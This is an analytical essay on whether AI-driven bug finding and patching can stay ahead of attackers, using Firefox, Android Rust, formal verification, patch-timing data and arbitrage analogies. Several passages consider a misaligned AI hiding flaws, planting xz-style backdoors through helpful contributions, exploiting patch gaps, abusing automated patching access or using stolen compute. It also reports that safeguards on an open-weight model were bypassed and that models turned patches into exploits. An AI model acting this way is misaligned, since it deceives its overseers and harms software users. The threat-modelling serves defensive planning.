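The separate discoveries also suggest that the head start may be short. If two companies made them within months of each other, a third could too, and Anthropic and OpenAI point out that American labs aren't the only ones doing this research. The two companies haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses. If they did, a company that fixes the weaknesses it finds would also fix most of those a rival would find, but the rival would probably find them soon. If they found different ones, there are probably more that neither has found.

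An algorithm may also have to be replaced more than once. The new standards are safe only as long as nobody finds a weakness in their mathematics, and the HAWK result shows that an AI-assisted attack can still break a design meant to resist quantum computers.

### Removing a whole class of flaw

Mozilla's engineers saw a more lasting kind of protection at work when they read the logs of the failed AI searches. Outside researchers had previously escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with JavaScript *prototypes*, shared templates from which other objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla had locked these templates by default instead of blocking each escape route separately. The models had tried this kind of escape many times and failed. Mozilla had made the change without knowing how many such routes existed, and it worked even against a model that could find hundreds of other flaws.

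The same approach works on a much larger scale with programming languages. In C and C++, the programmer must track which parts of the computer's memory are in use. A program may mistakenly keep using a piece of memory after releasing it, an error called *use-after-free*. An attacker who puts their own data there in the meantime may gain control of the program. Nine of the first twenty flaws in the Firefox 158 list involve this error. *Memory-safe languages* such as Rust prevent it. Rust's compiler rejects ordinary code that could make the mistake.

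The best-known results come from Android, Google's phone operating system. Jeff Vander Stoep and Alex Rebert's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) reports that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. The number of memory vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share did not fall only because other flaws became more common. Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025) puts the share for 2025 below 20%. By then, Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, before release, compared with its estimate of about 1,000 per million lines for C and C++.

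Google did this without rewriting most of the old code. It wrote new code in safe languages and let people find and fix the flaws in the old code over time. Vander Stoep and Rebert estimate that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. Safe languages lower the rate at which programmers introduce flaws. In the earlier example with tenfold discovery and instant fixes, if safe languages prevented 35 of the 50 new flaws each year, the number of hidden flaws would settle at 15 instead of 50.

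The strategy looks a little riskier now that AI can find 20-year-old bugs in Firefox. Old code has fewer flaws left that past searchers could find, but a better searcher may still find plenty. Mozilla says it can't stop everything to rewrite decades of C++ in Rust, especially as Rust prevents only certain classes of flaw, though very common ones. Two of the same twenty Firefox flaws are errors in the part of the browser that translates JavaScript into machine code. A translator written in Rust could keep its own memory safe and still produce faulty machine code.

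LWN readers disagreed about whether safe languages still matter once AI can review code. One wondered whether C would be fine as long as an AI had checked it. Another replied that AI makes safe languages more important, because attackers will exploit a new flaw much sooner after it ships. A third noted that the AI tools also find complex logic errors, which occur in every language. The second reader has the better argument about rogue systems, because a stronger model may find flaws that the reviewing model missed, but no model can find a use-after-free that the compiler prevented.

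### Proving that the code is right

In *formal verification*, someone writes a precise specification of what a program must do, and then a mathematical proof that the code meets it for every possible input. A small separate program checks each step of the proof. Unlike testing, which covers only the inputs tried, the proof also covers any input that a much more capable attacker might think of.

The main obstacle to proving software correct has been the labor it takes. In *seL4* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues verified the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of C. The proof took around 20 person-years, including the time spent building tools. Even if the work grew only in proportion to the amount of code, a proof for the 40 million lines of the Linux kernel would take about 92,000 person-years.

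AI could reduce this greatly, because a computer can check a proof whoever wrote it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, tested whether language models could write code together with a proof that it meets a given specification. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in a version of Rust and 27% in Lean, a language popular with mathematicians. On a set of pure Dafny proof tasks, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. These tasks are far smaller than verifying a browser, and newer models should do better, but the results suggest that human labour won't be the limit for much longer.

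As one LWN reader pointed out, verification checks that code meets its specification, but not that the specification matches what people wanted. In the hospital example, someone might prove that the booking program never runs an uploaded file as a command. If the specification doesn't mention who may read the files, the program can meet it and still show every patient's documents to anyone who asks. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, argues similarly that when Lean is used to check AI-discovered attacks, the result depends heavily on how the theorem is stated, and often only a human expert can check that statement.

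Proofs also depend on assumptions about everything around the verified code. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Pedro Fonseca and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems. The proofs had relied on false assumptions, for example about how the surrounding software behaved. Hardware can also break the assumptions. The Spectre attacks of 2018 extracted secrets from correct programs by exploiting how processors guess which instructions to run next.

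Still, verification helps with the danger that a misaligned AI will hide a flaw it has found. If the AI has to supply a proof that no flaw of a certain kind exists, it can't leave such a flaw in and pass a sound checker. People then have to trust the checker and read the specification carefully themselves, especially if the AI wrote it.

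## Do fixes reach the machines in use before attackers do?

Safe programming languages and proofs mostly protect new software. Software already in use still needs patches, and owners often take weeks or months to install them, while attackers often start exploiting the flaws within days.

### From a report to a patch

Suppose an AI finds the flaw in the hospital's booking program and reports it to the maker. The maker's staff first check that the flaw is real. A programmer writes a patch, other people test whether it breaks anything, and the maker releases it, often in a scheduled update. The hospital's technicians then have to notice the update, try it on their own systems and install it.

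Some of the best timings for the early stages are a few years old. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, gives makers 90 days to release a fix before it publishes the details. Ryan Schoen reported in *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022) that makers took 52 days on average in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Even before AI could write patches, Chrome's developers needed only about five days to publish a fix in the source code, and users then waited another 25 days for the release that contained it.

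The largest software makers now release far more fixes than they used to. In *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, Poireault (2026) reports that Microsoft broke its own record in three monthly updates in a row, and that its October update then covered more than 1,400 CVEs.

Volunteers who maintain open-source programs can't hire more staff when security reports pile up. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about a fifth of curl's security reports that year were AI-written nonsense, and that only about 5% of all the reports described a real vulnerability. Each report occupied three or four members of a seven-person team for half an hour to three hours. If three people spend an hour each on a report, a hundred reports take 300 hours to check and reveal five real flaws, or 60 hours per flaw.

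In January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws. *Security Stagflation*, by the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, lists curl's reward programme among those that shut because of their backlogs, along with the Internet Bug Bounty, which paid for reports of flaws in shared open-source software.

AI reports have become much better since then, as the Firefox results show. Stenberg saw an early sign of this in autumn 2025, when the researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a long list of problems found with AI tools, and the team fixed about 50 bugs as a result. Accurate reports waste less of a maintainer's time, but each one still needs a patch, so maintainers may now fall behind on fixing the bugs reported to them.

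Attackers can also exploit a maintainer's exhaustion. In 2024, a Microsoft engineer discovered a backdoor in xz, a compression tool that many Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan had planted it after spending about two years helping the overstretched maintainer and gaining enough trust to publish releases. A misaligned AI could offer the same kind of help to hundreds of projects at once, and much of the help would be genuine.

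### How long do owners take?

The telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly study of data breaches. Its 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. Help Net Security's summary, *Verizon DBIR* (2026), reports that about 13,000 organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fix a flaw completely rose from 32 days to 43.

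According to Poireault, the credit-rating company Moody's found longer medians of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to be using and 107 days for the rest. The data date from February 2026 and cover flaws published over the previous two years. The 107-day figure is more relevant to Christiano's argument. If a trustworthy AI finds a flaw before any attacker does, nobody has seen an attack that uses it, so owners treat it as less urgent.

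The security company Qualys, which supplied data to Verizon, reports a much shorter median of nine days. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) counts each flaw on each machine separately, which probably explains much of the difference. If a company fixes eight of its ten affected machines within nine days and the last one after 43, the typical machine is fixed within nine days even though the flaw stays open at the company for 43.

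Qualys also found that in 2025, 35% of the affected machines were still unpatched 28 days after the government listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024. About 9%, or 47 million cases, had no prospect of a fix soon. Abbasi concludes that teams are already patching as fast as people can, and that adding staff or more of the current kind of tools will not close the gap. Qualys sells automated patching, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

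Qualys's own numbers are more encouraging than that. Over four years, total cases grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million, and cases still open after 28 days grew from 31 million to 184 million. So owners fixed about 38 million cases within 28 days at the start of the period and about 343 million at the end. That ninefold increase slightly exceeds the growth in cases, though some of it may come from Qualys monitoring more machines. In 2025, however, cases rose by 78%, while fixes within 28 days rose by only about 59%. Both Verizon's and Qualys's figures end before the 2026 surge in published flaws.

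Even perfect patching would leave attackers with other ways in. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw. This was the most common starting point for the first time in the study's 19 years, but more than two thirds of breaches began some other way. Weak passwords and badly set permissions at outside suppliers take longer to fix than software flaws. Help Net Security reports that half of these problems took nearly eight months or longer to fix.

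### What a patch tells an attacker

A patch has to change the part of the program that contains the flaw, so comparing the old version with the new one shows an attacker where to look. The maker can keep the bug report private, as Mozilla normally does for several months to protect people who update late. But it can't hide the patch from attackers while giving it to everyone who needs it.

Attackers may learn about a flaw in open-source software before users are protected from it, because developers often publish a fix in the public source code days or weeks before the release that includes it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, call this interval the *patch gap*. They gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The model produced working attacks on six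 recent Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger closed model, built eight working attacks from 18 recent Firefox patches, and eight more from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public.

This used to take scarce expertise, so attacks took longer to begin. In 2018, Google measured an average of 63 days between a patch and the first attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google's incident-response business, Mandiant, estimated in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) that by 2025 the average was about minus seven days, meaning that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch came out. This doesn't show that most flaws were attacked before they were patched. If attackers start using three flaws five days after their patches and a fourth 43 days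 before its patch, the average is also minus seven.

A more recent measure counts from the day a flaw becomes public. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Cosandal and colleagues mention an especially fast case from 2026, in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents against newly published flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers. The attacker broke into the first real target in under four hours and eventually into at least 440 installations in 48 countries.

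Publishing a patch can increase the danger for a while. Suppose a flaw affects 1,000 servers, and a rogue system has a 5% chance of finding it without help. If nobody publishes anything, the system would get into 50 servers on average. Suppose instead that the maker publishes a patch, the system learns of the flaw from it, and owners install the patch at the rate Qualys measured. After 28 days, 350 servers are still open, and about 90 stay open for much longer, so this system could get into more servers than if the maker had published nothing.

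Publishing the patch makes more sense against a stronger system. If the system has a 90% chance of finding the flaw by itself, it can expect to get into 900 of the 1,000 servers when no patch is published. Publishing then helps a lot, even if a third of the owners are slow to install the patch. The case for finding and fixing everything therefore gets stronger as the expected attacker gets more capable. Owners who patch late still bear some of the harm, because weaker attackers also read the patches.

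### Organisations that patch late

Murphy and Stone argue that AI will most hurt *trailing-edge organisations*, their term for those that do little searching or fixing. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

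AI can make small firms worth attacking. Suppose breaking into a small firm takes $5,000 worth of skilled work and brings in $2,000. The attack loses money, however weak the firm's defences are. If AI cuts the cost of the work to $100, the attack becomes profitable even though the firm hasn't changed. Murphy and Stone add that AI lets less skilled people attack, and that it removes some of the habits and traces investigators use to identify attackers, so fear of arrest will deter fewer of them.

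Large, wealthy organizations can also be slow to install fixes. In March 2017, the makers of the web software Apache Struts announced a serious flaw. The US government warned the credit-reporting company Equifax about it, and Equifax's staff patched their systems within days, except for one old application they had missed. Attackers got in through that application in May, went unnoticed for 76 days, and took records on about 148 million Americans. Internal auditors had recommended years earlier that Equifax automate its patching and make a complete list of its equipment, but it had done neither in time. AI could probably have helped with the list, as could an ordinary inventory program.

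WannaCry, the other example Murphy and Stone describe, was malicious software that locked hundreds of thousands of computers and demanded payment. Microsoft had released the patch two months before the attack. The attack caused more than $4 billion in losses, around 16,000 times the roughly $250,000 the attackers received. The damage an attack causes is therefore a poor guide to how much money a rogue system could make from it. Control of that many computers might have been worth more to such a system than the ransom.

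The argument about trailing-edge organisations is strongest for firms that run their own servers and custom programs. A small firm that rents its email and accounting software from a large provider gets the provider's patches without doing anything. Murphy and Stone accept that some protection spreads this way, but note that many customers also run enough of their own software to need their own defences. Large AI companies are unlikely to look for vulnerabilities in custom programs, such as one used only by a single dairy.

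### Devices that get no more patches

Some owners can't patch their machines because the maker has stopped writing patches. Microsoft ended regular free support for Windows 10 in October 2025, when roughly 40% of Windows computers still ran it, though it offered another year of security updates to people who signed up. In May 2025, the FBI warned that criminals were taking over old home and office routers that no longer received updates.

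Buyers often can't tell when updates will stop. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission checked the web pages of 184 internet-connected products and, for almost 89% of them, couldn't find how long updates would last. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted the same year, will require makers of most such products to provide security updates, normally for at least five years, but it won't cover equipment people already own.

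In February 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to remove unsupported devices, such as routers and firewalls, from the edges of their networks, with deadlines of 12 and 18 months. These devices attract attackers because security software usually can't run on them. Kutscher reports that spies have used one malicious program to stay on such equipment for nearly 400 days. Devices that can't be patched are therefore often poorly guarded too, and attackers can keep exploiting them until someone replaces them.

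### When both sides speed up

The company from the earlier worked example had a fixed number of attackers. Cosandal and colleagues' queue model, published in October 2026, adds a *branching process*, in which each member of a population can produce more members. Here the members are attackers working on one flaw. Each active attacker draws in others at a rate $\lambda$, and attacks and then leaves at a rate $\theta$. The number of attackers therefore tends to grow as

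$$e^{\kappa t}, \qquad \kappa = \lambda - \theta.$$

Meanwhile defenders discover flaws at a rate $\delta$, so the share of flaws still undiscovered after time $t$ is $e^{-\delta t}$. Multiplying the two shows how much the oldest undiscovered flaws add to the average number of attacks:

$$e^{(\kappa - \delta)t}.$$

If $\kappa$ is smaller than $\delta$, this shrinks with time and the average is finite, but if $\kappa$ is larger, it grows without limit and the average is infinite. The same condition applies to patching, so a flaw's expected number of attacks is finite only if attackers multiply more slowly than defenders discover flaws and more slowly than defenders clear them from the queue.

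In the earlier example, doubling both sides' abilities made the average number of attacks per flaw infinite, because the attackers' growth rate rose to 2.2 times the defenders' original discovery rate. Defenders would have needed to become more than 2.2 times as fast to keep the average finite. By the model's formula, the average is about 46 if they become 2.25 times as fast and about 22 if they become 2.3 times as fast, so a small error in estimating either side's speed can double the predicted average or make it infinite.

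If AI doubled every rate in the model, including the rates at which attackers leave and new flaws arrive, each flaw would still suffer 34 attacks on average, as before AI, but in half the time. The model instead assumes that only the arrival of attackers speeds up. This is plausible if AI mainly makes it easier for new people to join, and less so if it mainly makes each attack quicker.

The average number of attacks may also be the wrong thing to count for a rogue system, which might need to get in only once. The same model gives the chance that defenders patch a flaw before any attacker discovers it. In the example, this chance rises from 13% to 23% when both sides double their abilities, because patching had been so slow before. So the change that makes the average number of attacks infinite also lets more flaws disappear without any attack. The chance of patching first matters more when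 a rogue system is looking for a way into one well-run company, while the average matters more for firms that leave a flaw open for years.

### How long is the head start?

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders through Project Glasswing instead of releasing it to everyone. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had similar models. That number counts discoveries rather than fixes. Mozilla is the clearest example of the whole process working, because it could patch its own browser and send the update to users automatically.

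The restriction gave defenders limited time. On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and held back its weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Selected security partners got access first. Once the weights were public, anyone could run the model. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They consider GLM-5.3 the kind of model they had been expecting, and it arrived less than five months after Mythos Preview.

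Other estimates of the lead are similar or somewhat longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses the research group Epoch AI's index, which combines several security tests, and finds that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. If Epoch counts back from the August release, those models date from early 2026, before Mythos Preview, so defenders may have had more time than Anthropic's comparison suggests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared earlier models and found a lag of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

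AISI's shorter figure comes from separate tasks that each test one skill. The longer one comes from a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to get through. On that network, GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The network had no active defenders, so the test is a better measure of the gap between models than of what either could do to a well-guarded company.

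The Moody's median of 107 days makes it possible to compare this lead with the speed of patching. Assume that owners fix a constant fraction of the remaining cases each day. If $t$ is the number of days since the patch came out, the share still open is

$$2^{-t/107}.$$

The results depend heavily on how soon the maker releases the patch. The last column assumes it takes the full 90 days that Project Zero allows:

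| Defenders' lead | Still open if the patch comes out at once | Still open if it takes 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 45% | 81% |
| 6.5 months | 28% | 50% |
| 12 months | 9% | 17% |

With Epoch's lead, a quarter to a half of the affected systems would still be vulnerable when attackers get a comparable model. Real repairs slow towards the end, as Qualys's 9% shows, so the 12-month figures are probably too optimistic. The table also assumes that defenders find every flaw on the first day. If they find one in the fifth month, they have only the last few weeks of the lead to fix it.

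Delaying a model's release by a few more weeks would help only a little. By the same formula, the two weeks for which Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 gave owners time to fix about 9% of the cases still open. Cutting the median time to fix from 107 days to 30 would help far more. With a lead of 6.5 months and a prompt patch, only about 1% of cases would then remain open.

Restricted release also has a drawback, because organisations outside the programme can't use the strongest model to search their own code. This hardly matters to a firm that runs only standard software, since the makers of that software can search it, but it matters more to a hospital with a program that a contractor wrote fifteen years ago.

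The lag of open-weight models measures how long defenders have before criminals, or a rogue system running on an open-weight model, can use today's best abilities. This also isn't quite the lead that Christiano's argument needs, because a misaligned system might instead be the newest closed model, acting against its developer. Defenders' head start over that model is the time since they began working with a model that could find most of the same flaws. If the developer runs each new model inside the company for months before putting it to work on important software, the head start could be negative.

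### Can AI do the patching too?

AI can already write a good share of the patches. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. It planted flaws in real open-source programs with 54 million lines of code, and seven teams' AI systems had to find and repair them without human help. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted, and supplied patches for 11. DARPA reported that a patch took 45 minutes on average and that a task cost about $152.

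The contest was easier than ordinary maintenance in one way, because its organisers knew what the planted flaws were and could check the patches against them. Google DeepMind tested automated repair on live projects with CodeMender, an AI agent that finds and fixes flaws. In *Introducing CodeMender* (2025), Raluca Ada Popa and Four Flynn reported that it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, including some with as many as 4.5 million lines of code. People reviewed every patch before it went out. Newer models are much better at writing code, so finding time for people to review patches should now be a bigger problem than producing them.

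Faster patch writing alone won't change the figures in the table by much, though. At most, it moves a case from the right-hand column to the middle one. Lowering the figure further requires faster installation, which also did better in Lohn and Jackson's model.

Owners have reasons to delay installing patches. In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (2002), Steve Beattie and colleagues weighed the risk of a faulty patch against the risk of an attack and found that the best times to install were 10 and 30 days after release. In July 2024, a faulty, automatically installed update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. But waiting 10 or 30 days looks dangerous when most exploitation begins within a week, and attackers may know about the flaw before the patch is released.

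A gradual rollout avoids much of this choice. If a maker sends an update to 1% of machines and watches them for a day before continuing, a mistake like CrowdStrike's crashes 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million, and everybody else gets the update one day later. AI could also test the update against a copy of each customer's systems, which hospital technicians rarely have time to do. Browsers and phones already update themselves with little trouble, so the main gains would be in servers and business software.

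Abbasi goes further and recommends automated systems that find and repair exposed machines without waiting for people. This would remove most of the delay. But a system with permission to change the software on every machine in a company would be far more valuable to an attacker than any of the flaws it repairs, and a misaligned system would already have that access. The company can limit the risk by letting the AI install only updates that the software's maker has signed and a separate system has tested. The AI then couldn't add its own code, though it could still leave a machine unpatched.

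That safeguard rules out using AI to write patches for devices whose makers have abandoned them. Many routers and cameras accept only updates signed by the maker anyway. If the maker has gone out of business, it may be impossible to install even a perfect patch, and the owner has to replace the device.

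## How quickly do arbitrage opportunities disappear?

A trader who profits from a price gap also helps to close it, whereas closing a software flaw takes separate work by everyone who runs the program. For decades, traders have used computers to find price gaps, so finance has a long record of automated searchers competing for the same gains. In the best-studied case, the gaps eventually closed about fourteen times as fast, but the profit from each one hardly changed.

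### One trade, step by step

Investors can bet on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, through a fund called SPY, which trades in New York at about a tenth of the index. They can also use a future called ES, which trades in Chicago. A future is a contract to buy or sell the index later at a price agreed now. Each ES contract is worth $50 times the index, or about as much as 500 shares of SPY.

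Suppose the index is at 1,120 and the fund costs $112.00 a share. Good news arrives, and the future jumps to 1,122.50 before the fund's price moves. A fast trader buys 500 shares of the fund for $56,000 and sells one future, worth $56,125. A moment later the fund rises to $112.25. The trader sells the shares for $56,125 and buys back the future at the price it sold for, making $125 before costs.

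The profit doesn't depend on where the market goes next. If the index drops to 1,100 before the trader closes both positions, the trader loses $1,000 on the shares and makes $1,125 on the future, so the profit is still $125.

The trader's own purchases narrow the gap, but the gap can also close without anyone profiting. Market makers, the firms that constantly offer to buy and sell the fund, also see the jump in Chicago and rush to cancel their old offers. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so the trader gets the old price only if the trader's order arrives before the cancellation.

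### Faster traders, the same profit

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) studied this pair of investments using data from 2005 to 2011. The median opportunity's duration fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points, or $4 per futures contract. The number of opportunities varied mainly with market volatility. An earlier draft (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) counted about a thousand opportunities a day, worth around $75 million a year in total, or roughly $300 each.

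A rough calculation shows how both can be true. If we treat the median duration as the average and assume a thousand gaps a day in both years, a gap was open for 97 seconds of the 23,400-second trading day in 2005 (0.4% of the time) and 7 seconds in 2011 (0.03%). Someone who checked the two prices at a random moment in 2011 would have been about one-fourteenth as likely to find a gap as in 2005, but the fastest trader would still have found a thousand a day. Budish and colleagues write that the race "just continually raises the bar for capturing them."

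A later system that was faster than everyone else could therefore collect the whole prize, however many traders had competed for it before, which would be a problem for Christiano's argument. But speed on this scale comes mostly from equipment and location, so a brilliant AI on rented servers would lose to a simple program running in the exchange's building. In 2010, the company Spread Networks finished a nearly straight cable between New York and Chicago that cost an estimated $300 million and cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. Light needs about 8 milliseconds for the round trip, so there isn't much left to gain.

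A few firms have also come to dominate the race. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) estimates that such races are worth about $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets, and that six firms account for over 80% of the wins and losses. *The Empirics of High Frequency Trading* (Budish) reports that each of the hundred largest shares in London has about one race a minute, and that the most common length is 5 to 10 millionths of a second. That is the length of the race between traders, so it isn't directly comparable with the 7 milliseconds for which a price gap stayed open. A rogue system could hardly join without specialised hardware and accounts that somebody would check.

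Exchanges could remove most of the prize by changing their rules. Budish and colleagues propose collecting orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then carrying them all out at a single price. If one trader is faster than another by $\delta$ and the auctions are $\tau$ apart, the advantage is worth only

$$\frac{\delta}{\tau}$$

of what it is worth now. With a lead of one millisecond and ten auctions a second, that is 1%, because the faster trader gains only when news arrives in the last millisecond before an auction. The rest of the time both traders know the news and have to compete on price. This resembles Mozilla's decision to lock JavaScript prototypes by default: a change in design did what any amount of racing for individual openings could not. Most exchanges still trade continuously, and many of them earn money by selling fast connections to the firms in the race.

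### What happens when a strategy becomes public?

Some opportunities take years to fade. Academics have published many *return predictors*, which are features of a company that have been associated with higher share returns in the past, such as a low price compared with the value of its assets. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff, 2016) tracked 97 of them beyond the years covered by the original studies. Returns were 26% lower after the original data ended but before publication, and 58% lower after publication. A strategy that had earned 10% a year would have earned 7.4% before publication and 4.2% after it.

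McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper limit on how much of the original result was luck, since researchers who try many patterns will publish some that worked by chance. They attribute the other 32 points to investors who read the research and traded on it. That explanation now looks weaker, because unpublished patterns found by a computer search through thousands of accounting ratios also lose about half their returns after the original period. Traders may have found many of these patterns on their own, or luck may have played a larger part than McLean and Pontiff allowed.

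A substantial part of the return survived for years after the trading strategies were published in journals. Some of it may be payment for risk rather than the result of mispricing, and competition won't remove that part. For example, shares in struggling companies may return more because they crash in recessions. The returns also fell less where the shares were volatile or hard to trade, which suggests that some investors knew about the gain and decided it wasn't worth pursuing.

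### Why some gaps stay open

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) why competition can't remove every opportunity for profit. If prices already reflected all available information, nobody who paid for research would earn the money back. People would stop doing research, and prices would stop reflecting what it could reveal. Prices therefore have to stay slightly wrong, by enough for traders to recover what they spend on research.

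Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Suppose each check for a price gap costs $c$, a gap is worth $g$, and a share $q$ of checks finds one that nobody has taken. More searchers join while checking is profitable, and they stop when the average gain equals the cost:

$$qg = c, \qquad q = \frac{c}{g}.$$

If a check costs $1 and a gap is worth $50, searchers stop joining once one check in 50 succeeds. If AI cuts the cost to one cent, they keep joining until only one check in 5,000 succeeds.

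Suppose a rogue system joins the market with stolen computers, so its checks cost it nothing. Each check earns it $qg$ on average, which equals $c$, the amount its honest competitors spend on a check. If AI cuts their cost per check from a dollar to a cent, the rogue system's average income per check also falls from a dollar to a cent. This happens even if the competitors don't know that the rogue system exists and don't find every gap, which is a strong point in Christiano's favour.

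The calculation assumes that everybody can recognise the same gaps, but a better searcher may see ones that others miss. Gregory Zuckerman reports in *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) that Medallion, a fund run by the mathematician Jim Simons's company Renaissance Technologies, averaged 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. Other automated traders were searching the same markets throughout. Similarly, Mythos found hundreds of flaws in Firefox after a weaker model had searched it. But Medallion limited its own size because its strategies worked less well with more money in them, so even the best searcher could take only a limited amount.

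An arbitrage opportunity can persist even when everyone sees it. In *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997), Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny pointed out that professional arbitrageurs mostly trade with other people's money. If a mispricing grows before it is corrected, the arbitrageur loses money in the meantime. The investors see the losses and withdraw, so the arbitrageur has to sell just when the opportunity is largest, which pushes the price even further from where it should be.

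The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management soon provided an example. The oil companies Royal Dutch and Shell split their profits 60 to 40, so Royal Dutch should have been worth one and a half times as much as Shell. In 1997, Royal Dutch traded at 8% to 10% above that, and the fund bet that the difference would shrink. By the autumn of 1998, it had grown to more than 20%. The fund was also losing heavily on other trades, and had to give up the position at a loss.

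A rogue system would have no investors who might panic and withdraw their money, so it could wait for prices to converge when a hedge fund couldn't. But it would need a lot of money to start with, and that money would have to stay for months or years in a brokerage account, where somebody could freeze it.

### Cryptocurrency exchanges

*Trading and Arbitrage in Cryptocurrency Markets* (Igor Makarov and Antoinette Schoar, 2020) found that bitcoin cost on average over 15% more in South Korea than in the United States between December 2017 and early February 2018. For several days the difference reached about 40%. Everyone could see the gap, and cryptocurrency trades day and night on many separate exchanges, which suits automated traders. But Korea's capital controls made it hard to move the proceeds abroad, and a smarter trading program doesn't remove that obstacle. Prices on exchanges within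 the same country stayed much closer together.

*Decentralised exchanges* are programs that run on a blockchain, a shared public record of transactions. A bot can buy and sell in a single transaction that either happens completely or not at all. It can sometimes borrow the money for the purchase if it repays the loan within the same transaction, so a rogue system with almost no money could take part.

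A later misaligned system might not keep much of the profit from an arbitrage opportunity it wins. In *Flash Boys 2.0* (2020), Philip Daian and colleagues observed bots on the Ethereum blockchain bidding against each other to have their transactions go first. If two bots spot the same price gap worth $100, each can offer a higher fee to whoever orders the transactions, until most of the $100 goes to fees. This limits the advantage of a slightly better bot more than a speed race does. A trader who is a millionth of a second ahead in a speed race takes the whole profit, but a bot in an auction has to outbid its rival, so it keeps only the small amount by which the trade is worth more to it than the rival would have paid.

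### Prediction markets

On the prediction market Polymarket, people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens. Suppose an election has three candidates, and "yes" shares for each cost 40, 35 and 20 cents. Exactly one candidate will win, so a trader who buys one share of each pays 95 cents and is certain to receive $1.

*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) estimated that traders made about $40 million from such gaps between April 2024 and April 2025. The most successful account made just over $2 million in 4,049 transactions, an average of about $500 each. The top ten accounts took about a fifth of the total, so profits were much less concentrated than in the speed races in shares.

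Only about $95,000 of the total came from gaps between separate markets, such as one on who wins an election and another on the winning margin. These are harder to find because someone has to work out how the two questions are related. Saguillo and colleagues used a language model to look for related pairs among markets on the 2024 US election. An automatic filter left 374 candidate pairs, and only 13 passed a manual check. The model often confused similar questions, such as who would win the popular vote and who would win the presidency.

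The $40 million is probably far too high as a measure of riskless profit. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) found only $291,424 for the same twelve months. The larger estimate treats purchases up to about an hour apart as parts of one trade. It can therefore count someone as an arbitrageur who bought "yes", saw the news change and then bought "no", even though they took a risk between the two purchases. The smaller estimate counts only complete sets of shares that a trader put together within ten minutes, or bought within about ten seconds of converting them on the platform. It must miss some slower trades, but is likely closer to what a trader could collect without risk.

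### Have AI agents closed the gaps?

Polymarket lets traders convert some combinations of shares into cash before the event is decided. Gebele and colleagues found that the median profit per conversion was about $1 until July 2024, about 20 cents from then until the end of 2025, and about 8 cents by early 2026. They think growing competition could explain this 92% fall, but so could changes in which markets people trade and how heavily. They don't separate AI agents from ordinary trading programs, so the fall can't be attributed to AI.

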